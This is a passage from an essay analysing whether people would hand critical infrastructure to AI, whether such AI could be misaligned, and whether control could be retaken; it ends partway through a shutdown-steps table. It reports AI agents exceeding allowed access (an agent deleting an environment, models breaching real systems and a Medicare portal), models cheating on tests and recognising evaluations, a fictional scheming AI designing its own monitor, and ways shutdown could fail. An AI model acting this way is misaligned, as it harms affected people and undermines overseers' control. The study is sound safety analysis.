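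Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region of China, and Amazon said the other incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both accounts of the December case could be correct, since the permissions explain why the agent could delete the environment but not why it chose to. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including review by a second engineer before anyone gets access to live systems.

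A far larger AWS outage, in October 2025, came from older automation. By Amazon's account, two copies of a program that updates internet addresses interfered with each other and left a major database service with no address. The automation could not repair the fault, so engineers had to do it by hand, and many other companies' services failed in the meantime. This simple program did much more damage than the coding agent because much more depended on it.

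### Machine speed and human oversight

The time available for human intervention varies enormously between these uses:

| Use | Time scale | What people can do | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid forecasts and planning | Hours to years | Reject the result | Advice |
| Protective relays | Fractions of a second | Set the rule in advance | Unsupervised but revocable |
| High-speed trading | Millionths of a second | Set limits and cancel open orders | Unsupervised but revocable |
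| Targeting tools | Seconds to hours | Refuse to authorise a strike | Advice |
| Drones that finish an attack alone | Seconds | Choose the target | Action after approval, which people may be unable to stop |
| Self-repairing networks | Seconds to minutes | Change the rules or take over | Unsupervised but revocable |
| Coding agents in the cloud | Minutes | Restrict permissions | Anything from advice to unsupervised action |

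Thapa and colleagues use the term "speed-oversight gap" for the mismatch between how fast machines act and how fast people can check them. They add that many physical failures take hours to spread between systems, which gives operators time to respond, but failures that pass through shared software could spread as fast as the software runs.

They propose judging safeguards by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its effective containment. After detection, someone has to confirm that the alarm is real, work out what is happening, get permission to act, act, and check that the action worked. In the imaginary control room, where the system issues 180 switching orders an hour, suppose detection takes one minute and the other steps take nine. The system issues 30 more orders before anyone contains it. A detector twice as fast would prevent only one or two of them, because people account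 for most of the delay.

Trading firms and the engineers who set protective relays deal with this gap by limiting in advance what the machine can do. That is harder with a general-purpose agent, which is useful partly because it finds solutions nobody thought to specify. Kiro found such a solution when it deleted the environment.

Slowing the system down would not solve every problem either. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant only gives advice. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure. The operator, who is tired and handling several alarms, accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which makes the mistake harder to trace. The operator has the right to refuse the advice, and might have the time, but has no good reason to suspect it.

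The evidence for this scenario is uneven. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 deal with new abilities for attackers and defenders, 40 with who controls the outcome, and only 23 with failures that spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues caution that these counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often incidents happen. They found little direct evidence of AI failures spreading from one kind of infrastructure to another.

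### Finding out what the systems did

People also need records to learn from a system's mistakes and decide how much to delegate next. Trading has relatively good records because EU rules require high-frequency firms to keep time-stamped records of every order. But a record of what an algorithm did may not explain why it did it. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it, and 34% said they understood it completely.

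Utilities may be worse off. An expert told Wilden that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, and no published survey confirms it. An opinion article in Utility Dive makes a similar claim about cybersecurity. In its illustrative example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool reduces these to 500 for staff to examine. The article argues that most utilities could not show why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. The tool makes the final decision on 95% of the events, because nobody looks at them again, even though staff would call it an adviser.

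Incomplete oversight of AI extends beyond utilities. Geller (2026), in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI’s sprawl*, reported that three-quarters of organisations admit they do not fully oversee what AI agents and tools do with their user accounts. Employees may also use AI without telling anyone. Thapa and colleagues describe how staff at infrastructure operators could use public chatbots to troubleshoot or write code, with no security review or log.

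On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, along with the policies that govern it. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported the commission's concern that AI was creating new risks for critical infrastructure, including invented outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Some of these utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, are also partners in Brookhaven's Genesis project.

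The order defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. That covers both software that forecasts demand and software that operates breakers, so regulators with a complete list could still have to work out which systems only advise and which can act.

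## Why people might hand over control willingly

According to premise L1, people will go well beyond the limited delegation of 2026 and willingly give a superintelligence effective control of critical infrastructure, one step at a time.

### The best system gets the work

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will hand over control willingly, based on how they choose tools. Companies use the best AI they can find or afford, and they switch when a better one appears. Switching has become easier because AI can do much of the work of converting old data and software. The leading AI companies each want to build one system that outperforms every person and every other AI. If one of them succeeds, its customers will want that system for the same reasons they wanted the last one. There will be no obvious point to stop, since each version is only somewhat better than the one before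 and some experts will always argue that one more step is safe. People might agree that a system is dangerous only after they have come to rely on it, so it could gain control without having to seize it.

One of the essay's examples is a DeepMind system that in 2016 cut the energy Google used to cool its servers by 40%. What happened next supports the essay better than the saving does, because within about two years Google gave the system direct control, largely to save operators work. At first the system only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. DeepMind explained in 2018 that operators had found this too much work, so Google now let the system control the cooling itself, within safety limits. Operators still supervised it and could take over at any time, but they no longer had to approve each step.

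AI developers have also been less cautious than some safety researchers expected. According to the essay, those researchers used to debate whether companies would keep powerful systems physically cut off from the internet. Instead, companies let their models write and run code, often with little real oversight, and customers rushed to connect the models to tools and databases.

Most of this evidence comes from software, where people can usually fix mistakes easily, so it is weaker evidence about circuit breakers and missiles. The essay's claim that people "immediately" connect the best system to anything useful is plainly false of electric utilities, which prefer to let someone else try a new technology first. L1 could still be true if utilities connect the system slowly.

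### When does caution pay?

The essay's two investment firms use equally good AI, but one reviews each recommendation and the other follows its system blindly. The essay gives no figures, so suppose the reviewing firm makes 20 trades a day and the blind firm 1,000, and each trade earns $100 on average. Suppose also that one recommendation in a million would be disastrous, and that a review would always catch it.

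Over four years of 250 trading days each, the blind firm makes a million trades and can expect one disaster. The reviewing firm makes 20,000 trades and earns $2 million before paying its reviewers.

| Cost of a disaster | Blind firm's average result over four years | Reviewing firm's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $2 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $2 million |
| $98 million | $2 million | $2 million |
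| $500 million | Loss of $400 million | $2 million |

The reviewing firm does better only if a disaster costs more than $98 million, which is almost everything the firm that doesn't review earns between disasters. The threshold is that high because the reviewing firm misses 98% of its trades.

Even when disasters cost $500 million, investors might not see that caution is better. A firm that skips review has a 78% chance of avoiding disaster in any given year, and in a year without one it earns 50 times as much as a rival that reviews. The cautious firm could lose its clients long before a disaster showed that it was right.

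The blind firm's owners may not pay for the disaster either. If they keep $20 million in the firm and withdraw profits as they come in, they can lose only about $20 million, and creditors and customers bear the rest. Over four years they still come out roughly $80 million ahead, however large the disaster. If the disaster were a loss of human control over the economy, the reviewing firm would suffer it too, so its caution would never give it an advantage.

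The essay leaves out a third kind of firm, which follows the AI without review but limits how much it can lose on any trade. Suppose the limit is $1 million and reduces the average profit to $90 a trade. This firm makes $89 million over four years, including the loss from its one disaster, so it makes more than the blind firm whenever an unlimited disaster would cost more than $11 million. Real trading firms work somewhat like this. The approach depends on knowing how much a firm could lose on a trade, which is much easier than knowing what a superintelligence's plan for a whole power grid could do.

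### Checking less without deciding to

People may also stop checking a system's output before anyone tells them to. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when one's own judgement or other evidence should count against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

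The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to under half. All of them were trained to read these images, and they were under no competitive pressure to hurry.

Experience helped the radiologists, but people get experience by doing the work themselves. Even experts might be like the least experienced radiologists when working with a superintelligence. The study can't show how people would behave with a system that was almost never wrong. Such a system would mislead them less often, but it would also give them less reason to stay alert.

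*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar with AI agents, based on published research and 14 expert interviews. As agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what they have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but it suggests that "willingly" in L1 is slightly too strong. The imaginary grid company's board could vote to keep human approval and still lose effective control if its dispatchers came to trust the system enough.

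### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who object to handing over control could lose the power to make their objections count. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot work without them. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

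If AI does most of the work, companies and governments could stop needing people. Wages would shrink, leaving people with less power as consumers. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and use AI for policing and defence. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. In the grid case, dispatchers who think the switching system is unsafe can threaten to strike, but the threat works only while the company needs them.

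People might hand over control willingly partly because firms that keep strict human oversight may lose to firms that don't. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. And people have less reason to learn a skill that they expect AI to take over, so fewer people may be able to do the work when someone wants to return it to humans.

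The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that money lobbying against limits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system were hostile and each did what its owner asked. Their argument is therefore broader than the MIRI essay's, and making each system safer does less to answer it.

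The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who are no longer needed will become powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Norway remains a democracy despite its vast oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depend on working people for nearly everything they do, so neither case shows what would happen if that dependence ended. No existing country can show this. Their account also assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people in most roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption common to those scenarios.

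### A scenario of delegation under rivalry

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a handover could happen in a race between the United States and China. In one of its two endings, called "race", researchers at the American company OpenBrain find signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against them. They want to suspend it and go back to an older model, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

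Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy, from running power plants more efficiently to winning the arms race. The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy but keeps the monitoring system, which Agent-5 largely designed. China offers major concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they overcome their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop. Chinese systems make the same case in Beijing. Officials still have to formally approve Agent-5's major decisions, but by then they nearly always accept its recommendations, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

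The later steps assume that L2 is true, because they depend on a scheming AI that manipulates people. The committee's vote illustrates L1 better, because its members make an understandable choice under pressure with inconclusive evidence. If two members had switched sides, the committee would have suspended Agent-4, and the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027 branches from the same point. Its authors found the race ending more plausible but thought slowing down was the better choice.

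### Why adoption could stay slow

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 cases of software being used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they are likely to commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, even though newer ones were available.

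Complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, after experiences like this, people will demand that a system prove itself in less critical work before they trust it with important decisions.

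Narayanan and Kapoor also think that governments know how to stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all did so while other people bore the cost of accidents, and regulation shifted more of that cost to the companies. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, also aggressive, was facing lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, and Narayanan and Kapoor could not yet tell how much its approach would harm it. Four companies are a small sample, but Waymo's success is a counterexample to the rule that the careless firm wins.

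The owners of the blind investment firm would also stop trading blindly if they were liable for the full $500 million cost of a disaster. They may not have $500 million, so a government might require insurance. If an insurer knew that each trade had a one in a million chance of disaster, it would charge at least $500 a trade, which is more than the $100 the firm earns. Insurance works less well for a superintelligence, because insurers would have no record of past failures to estimate the odds from, and a failure across the whole economy could bankrupt them too.

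Medicine has several such brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* mentions malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. European law adds a duty of human oversight. Bignami's *Balancing Innovation and Control* notes that the EU's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk, which may protect patients but also hinder innovation.

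Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the MIRI essay that requiring a person to approve every action usually ends with the person rubber-stamping decisions, or with a less safe competitor winning. They hope other kinds of control will work instead, including audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs. An investment firm that limits its losses is a simple example.

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in these methods partly because they believe AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They regard superintelligence, as usually described, as an incoherent idea. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis might be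 wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Self-improvement would not by itself repeal licensing laws, though, so a regulator could still refuse to let a superintelligence run the grid, however clever it was. But a technology can be adopted slowly without being refused. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, electricity took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, but owners eventually rebuilt their factories around it. If AI follows that path, L1 would come true late, and people would have more time to find out whether L2 and L3 were also true.

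### When human control becomes the unsafe option

Liability, regulation and insurance generally favour the safer option. Today that often means keeping a person in charge, but better AI could change this. The MIRI essay describes a hypothetical hospital that saves 100 patients a week, adopts AI, and then saves 200. Saving 100 was acceptable before, but removing the AI would now mean choosing to let 100 people die each week who could have been saved.

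The pressures that had slowed adoption could then start to speed it up. Courts that once punished doctors for trusting a machine might punish them for ignoring it, and insurers might charge hospitals more for relying on people. Paragon Health Institute (2024), an American health policy group, already points out that patients can suffer when better AI products reach the market late, as well as when products are faulty. CEPA, a think tank, makes a similar case about driving. It cites a company's simulation of fatal crashes in Arizona, in which replacing either car in a two-car collision with an autonomous one prevented most of the deaths, though the company had an interest in that result. The self-driving example now supports both sides, because the careful safety record that helped Waymo beat Cruise is also an argument for replacing human drivers.

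The hospital example shows why a hospital would keep using AI, but not why it would stop requiring a doctor's approval. If the hospital saves 190 patients a week with approval, and the other ten die because approval takes too long, dropping approval would save about 520 lives a year. That is a strong reason to drop it, and the hospital could measure the benefit within months. But its records would contain nothing about the chance that the same system might one day fail in every hospital at once. A grid company would face the same difficulty if its dispatchers' delays caused small blackouts every month, but removing the dispatchers risked a disaster that had never happened.

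A regulator could respond by requiring limits on the system, or regular practice in working without it, and accepting that some people would die as a result. Whether voters would tolerate that is uncertain. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree profoundly about the future of AI, but their joint follow-up in November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, opposed letting AI control critical systems autonomously. Neither side yet faces a weekly count of the people who die because of that rule.

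Outside constraints on handing control to AI are fewest for weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. Armies do not insure themselves against losing wars, so no insurer can demand that they keep a human in control. If soldiers die because a human reacted too slowly, that is an argument for removing the human. The main American rule requiring human judgement over the use of force is a Department of Defense directive, and the department can rewrite it.

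## Whether a far more capable system would do what people want

Willingly handing over control would be much less worrying if people knew the system would do what they wanted. According to premise L2, nobody could be assured of that, because the system might make serious mistakes or might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it want.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

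Developers shape a modern AI system's goals through training instead of writing them in directly. The system attempts many tasks, a score measures how well it did, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The argument for expecting misalignment starts with the difference between that score and what people want.

Suppose the grid company trains its switching system in a simulator. The company scores each plan by the money it saves, with a heavy penalty for any power cut longer than five minutes. One plan saves $10,000 an hour and cuts nobody off. Another saves $14,000 an hour but repeatedly cuts off 2,000 homes for four minutes at a time. A dispatcher would reject the second plan, but training favours it because the score has no penalty for four-minute cuts.

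The company can add a penalty for short cuts once somebody notices them. But each correction closes only a gap that people have found, and a more capable system would be better at finding plans that score well for reasons nobody foresaw. Even if the score had no gaps, a system that pursues reliable power and one that pursues good readings on the company's meters would score the same as long as the meters worked. They would behave differently only once there was a way to improve the readings without improving the supply.

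AI models already exploit gaps of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. According to UK AISI, the model was so persistent that it tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

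The rest of the argument is about what a capable system would do with whatever goal it ended up with. Bales (2024) sets out the reasoning in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, though he is sceptical of parts of it. Money, computing power and energy help with many different goals, so a system that chooses actions because they promote its goal has reason to acquire them. It also has reason to avoid being stopped, even if it has no survival instinct. The switching system, for example, can't cut next year's costs if the company replaces it this year. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

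How much power a system would seek depends on how broad its goal is. In Bales's example, a trading system that has to advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for extra power, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals. He also mentions that training might instil restrictions on the means a system uses, so that it would reject harmful plans even when they scored well.

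Running infrastructure is closer to the money-maker's task, because a grid has to keep working across a whole region, both now and next year. The company could ask its system for one switching order at a time, but its staff would then have to do the long-term planning, which is much of the work they hoped to hand over.

### Why infrastructure raises the stakes

Cutting power to 2,000 homes on a live grid stops lifts and home ventilators, whereas in a simulator it only changes a number. A comparable mistake by a trading system could empty a pension fund. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) name nuclear command, power grids and finance as systems through which losing control of a highly capable AI could become catastrophic. People might deploy the AI in these systems deliberately, or it might spread into them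 on its own in pursuit of its goals.

Critical infrastructure also consists largely of things a system would have reason to seek under instrumental convergence, since electricity, money, communications and weapons are useful for almost any purpose. A misaligned system without them would have to earn, steal or bargain for them, and people might notice in time. After a handover, it would already have them. The same misalignment is therefore more dangerous if L1 is true.

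### The incidents of 2026

One of UK AISI's tests went badly wrong in a way that resembles the training argument. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened security. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls the incident one of several across the sector.

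Anthropic had found other incidents in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so they might have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. However, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames these incidents and the UK one not only on poor security but also on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

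To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as severe, which is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic was relying on Claude to check Claude. Dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give the rate of serious misbehaviour, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so gave the model little opportunity to do this kind of harm. The UK test's figure of a fifth can't be applied to Mythos 5 in ordinary jobs either, since few employers ask a model to break into a network with its safeguards off. Neither figure can be used as the rate of harm for a system running a power grid.

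OpenAI had similar trouble when its models tried to hack Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the solution to a benchmark, as The Decoder reported. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the attack surprised OpenAI, and in August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These cases don't give a failure rate either, because the number of tasks that went well is missing.

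In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A three-month delay would be far too long if an agent controlling a power grid did something similar.

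### How far good behaviour in tests can reassure

Some models may behave well in a test because they recognise it as a test, a problem that UK AISI calls evaluation awareness. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

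The model could consider the possibility that it was being tested without believing it, or without behaving better because of it. If it had the same suspicion during real work, its good behaviour in tests might carry over. But testers had few chances to see what it did when it suspected nothing, and those cases would have been the most informative.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment existed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only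 from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low would not apply to a superintelligence, which by definition would not have those limits.

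These incidents show that the methods of 2026 sometimes produced systems that did harm nobody had asked for. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended. Something like L2 is therefore true of existing systems. The incidents do not show how likely a superintelligence is to be misaligned, because none of the models involved was a superintelligence and developers may train one quite differently.

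Some evidence could count against L2, and it would be unfair to count every incident in its favour while dismissing all good behaviour as an act. Researchers could train models to have hidden faults and test whether investigators who don't know the faults can find them every time. Anthropic's risk report already draws on experience with deliberately adversarial training processes. Developers could also publish predictions of how each new model will behave and build a record of being right. Such evidence would be more convincing if it held up as models became more capable, though a superintelligence would still be a large step beyond anything tested.

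### Malfunction without misalignment

A perfectly aligned system can still make mistakes. If a meter freezes, the switching system might treat a line as idle and disconnect it, cutting power to a hospital that everyone wanted to protect. Stix and colleagues call failures that do not come from misalignment "pure malfunctions". Even a very capable model can go wrong. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model completed some that no public model tested by METR had completed, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

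Barrett and colleagues point out that the AIs in a larger system may each operate exactly as their makers trained them to and still create a hazard together. For example, two neighbouring grid operators' systems might each respond sensibly to a surge by sending power to the other, and overload the lines between them.

Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions would remain a danger even if researchers solved alignment. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put society in a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction, and it is hard to show that no malfunction will ever occur. They conclude that people would have to keep the danger in check indefinitely through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can affect, and emergency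 plans.

Malfunctions would almost certainly continue, but it is less clear whether one could end human control. An aligned system that made a mistake would accept correction and help repair the damage, so most malfunctions would be harmful but temporary. The worst exceptions are mistakes that nobody can repair, such as launching nuclear missiles. A malfunction might also corrupt the system's goals and so cause misalignment. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

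### Could people bargain with a misaligned system?

A misaligned system might prefer trade to conquest. Bales compares it to a country that wants what another country produces. War is expensive and the aggressor may lose, so trade is often the better way to get it. People would probably retaliate against a system that used force, with the help of any AI they still controlled. If several powerful systems were competing, people could side with some against others.

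Bargaining protects people only if they have something to offer or some way to retaliate. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of abilities in which a system could overpower people but would still gain from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. A less capable system could not dominate people, and a far more capable one would have little reason to. The far more capable system might still ruin people without dominating them, by taking land, energy and materials for its own use. Bales regards the claims needed to establish such an extreme outcome as speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

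Handing over infrastructure would weaken people's bargaining position, because they would have given up much of what they could threaten to withhold. Even a good bargain would get them only what the system was prepared to accept. The prospect of cooperation gives reason to expect fewer catastrophes, but it therefore does not refute L2.

### Does alignment improve with capability?

More capable models understand better what people mean, so some failures should become rarer, probably including the misread instructions that METR saw. Some evidence about behaviour is also encouraging. UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would continue attempts to sabotage safety research that were already under way. Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage 3% of the time, while its successor, Opus 4.7, never did.

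Sonnet 4.6, however, continued 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 7%, so newer models did not improve consistently. UK AISI urged caution about all these figures because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misalignment.

Anthropic's published assessments of risk did not improve over the year either. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on ai.rud.is about that month's report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The ratings depend on both a model's alignment and the harm it could do, so they could rise just because the models became more capable.

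A system could also understand what people want without pursuing it, just as a fraudster may understand customers extremely well. Better understanding would remove failures that come from confusion, but a system that had learned to pursue its score would get better at that too. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, a far more capable system could behave badly even if the models before it had behaved well.

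### Would AI make fewer mistakes than people?

Human operators get tired and distracted, and a superintelligence would probably make far fewer mistakes. Keeping people in charge could then lead to deaths, as when hospital patients die waiting for a doctor's approval. But a system with a low average error rate can still cause a worse kind of disaster.

Suppose 100 grid companies with human dispatchers each have one serious blackout every ten years. That makes ten a year in total, for different reasons and on different days, so neighbouring companies can usually help. All 100 then adopt the same AI system, and each company's blackouts fall to one every 50 years. If the blackouts are independent, there are now two a year. But copies of one system share its flaws. If a single flaw causes every blackout, the average is still two a year, but all 100 grids fail together once every 50 years and no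 company has power to spare for its neighbours.

Using systems from several makers would reduce this danger, but some companies would have to use a system that isn't the best available. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems can excel at difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones, so companies would also have to guard against failures that people don't expect. A low error rate is not evidence of alignment, because a misaligned system could run the grid flawlessly for as long as doing so served its goal.

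### A well-meaning system that nobody can remove

Imagine a superintelligence that runs the grid, the markets, the networks and the country's defences better than people ever did. It is kind, and nobody goes hungry, but nobody can remove it. Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people, and they apply to this case quite differently:

| Form of disempowerment | What people lose | Under the well-meaning system |
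|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | The ability to build good lives for themselves | Absent, if the system leaves people free to run their own lives |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the decisions that shape civilisation | Present to the extent that the system makes those decisions itself |
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | Arguably present, even if the system never overrules anyone |

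Domination is the most contentious of the three. Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that the ability to control someone can be enough for domination, even if no one uses it. On this view, an enslaved person whose owner never gives an order is still not free. Bales also cites Robert Sparrow, who argues that people should want to avoid domination by AI even if the AI never uses its power over them.

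Power over people can be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play, with their consent and for their benefit. A superintelligence might have equally good motives. But players can leave the team and the club can hire another coach, whereas people might be unable to opt out of a superintelligence's control or replace it once it runs critical infrastructure.

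Democracies already give some important decisions to experts whom voters cannot easily overrule. In 1998 the British Parliament gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, partly because politicians may be tempted to cut them before elections. The government still sets the inflation target and can give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can repeal the arrangement. The European Central Bank is harder to change because every EU country would have to agree to amend the treaties that set its main objective. But its powers are mostly confined to money and banking, and its leaders' terms expire. The well-meaning superintelligence would have much wider powers and no end to its term.

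If people wanted to be able to remove the system, one that did what they wanted would presumably let them. If it refused because it predicted, perhaps correctly, that they would misuse that ability, it would be doing what it judged best for them instead of what they wanted, so it would no longer be an exception to the worry behind L2. Even if the system did not resist removal, people might depend on it too heavily to manage without it, a possibility that belongs to L3.

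People might still accept such a system in return for good government, but they would also be accepting it for their descendants. Ideas of good government change. A system that faithfully enforced the English values of 1800 would have kept most married women from controlling their own property. The system could also go wrong. If it had a 99.9% chance each year of remaining well-meaning and competent, it would have about a 90% chance of staying that way for a century, but only a 37% chance of doing so for a thousand years. A central bank with the same odds would probably also go wrong eventually, but a parliament could then replace its governors or rewrite its mandate.

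## Whether people could take control back

People could correct a superintelligence that went wrong if they could switch it off and manage without it. Premise L3 is that they could not do both, because the system would resist or they would depend on it too much.

### From detection to the power switch

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, lists six steps for stopping an out-of-control system in the United States. It makes cutting the electricity, the remedy many people think of first, the last step because a power cut is the most costly and least precise.

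| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
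| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
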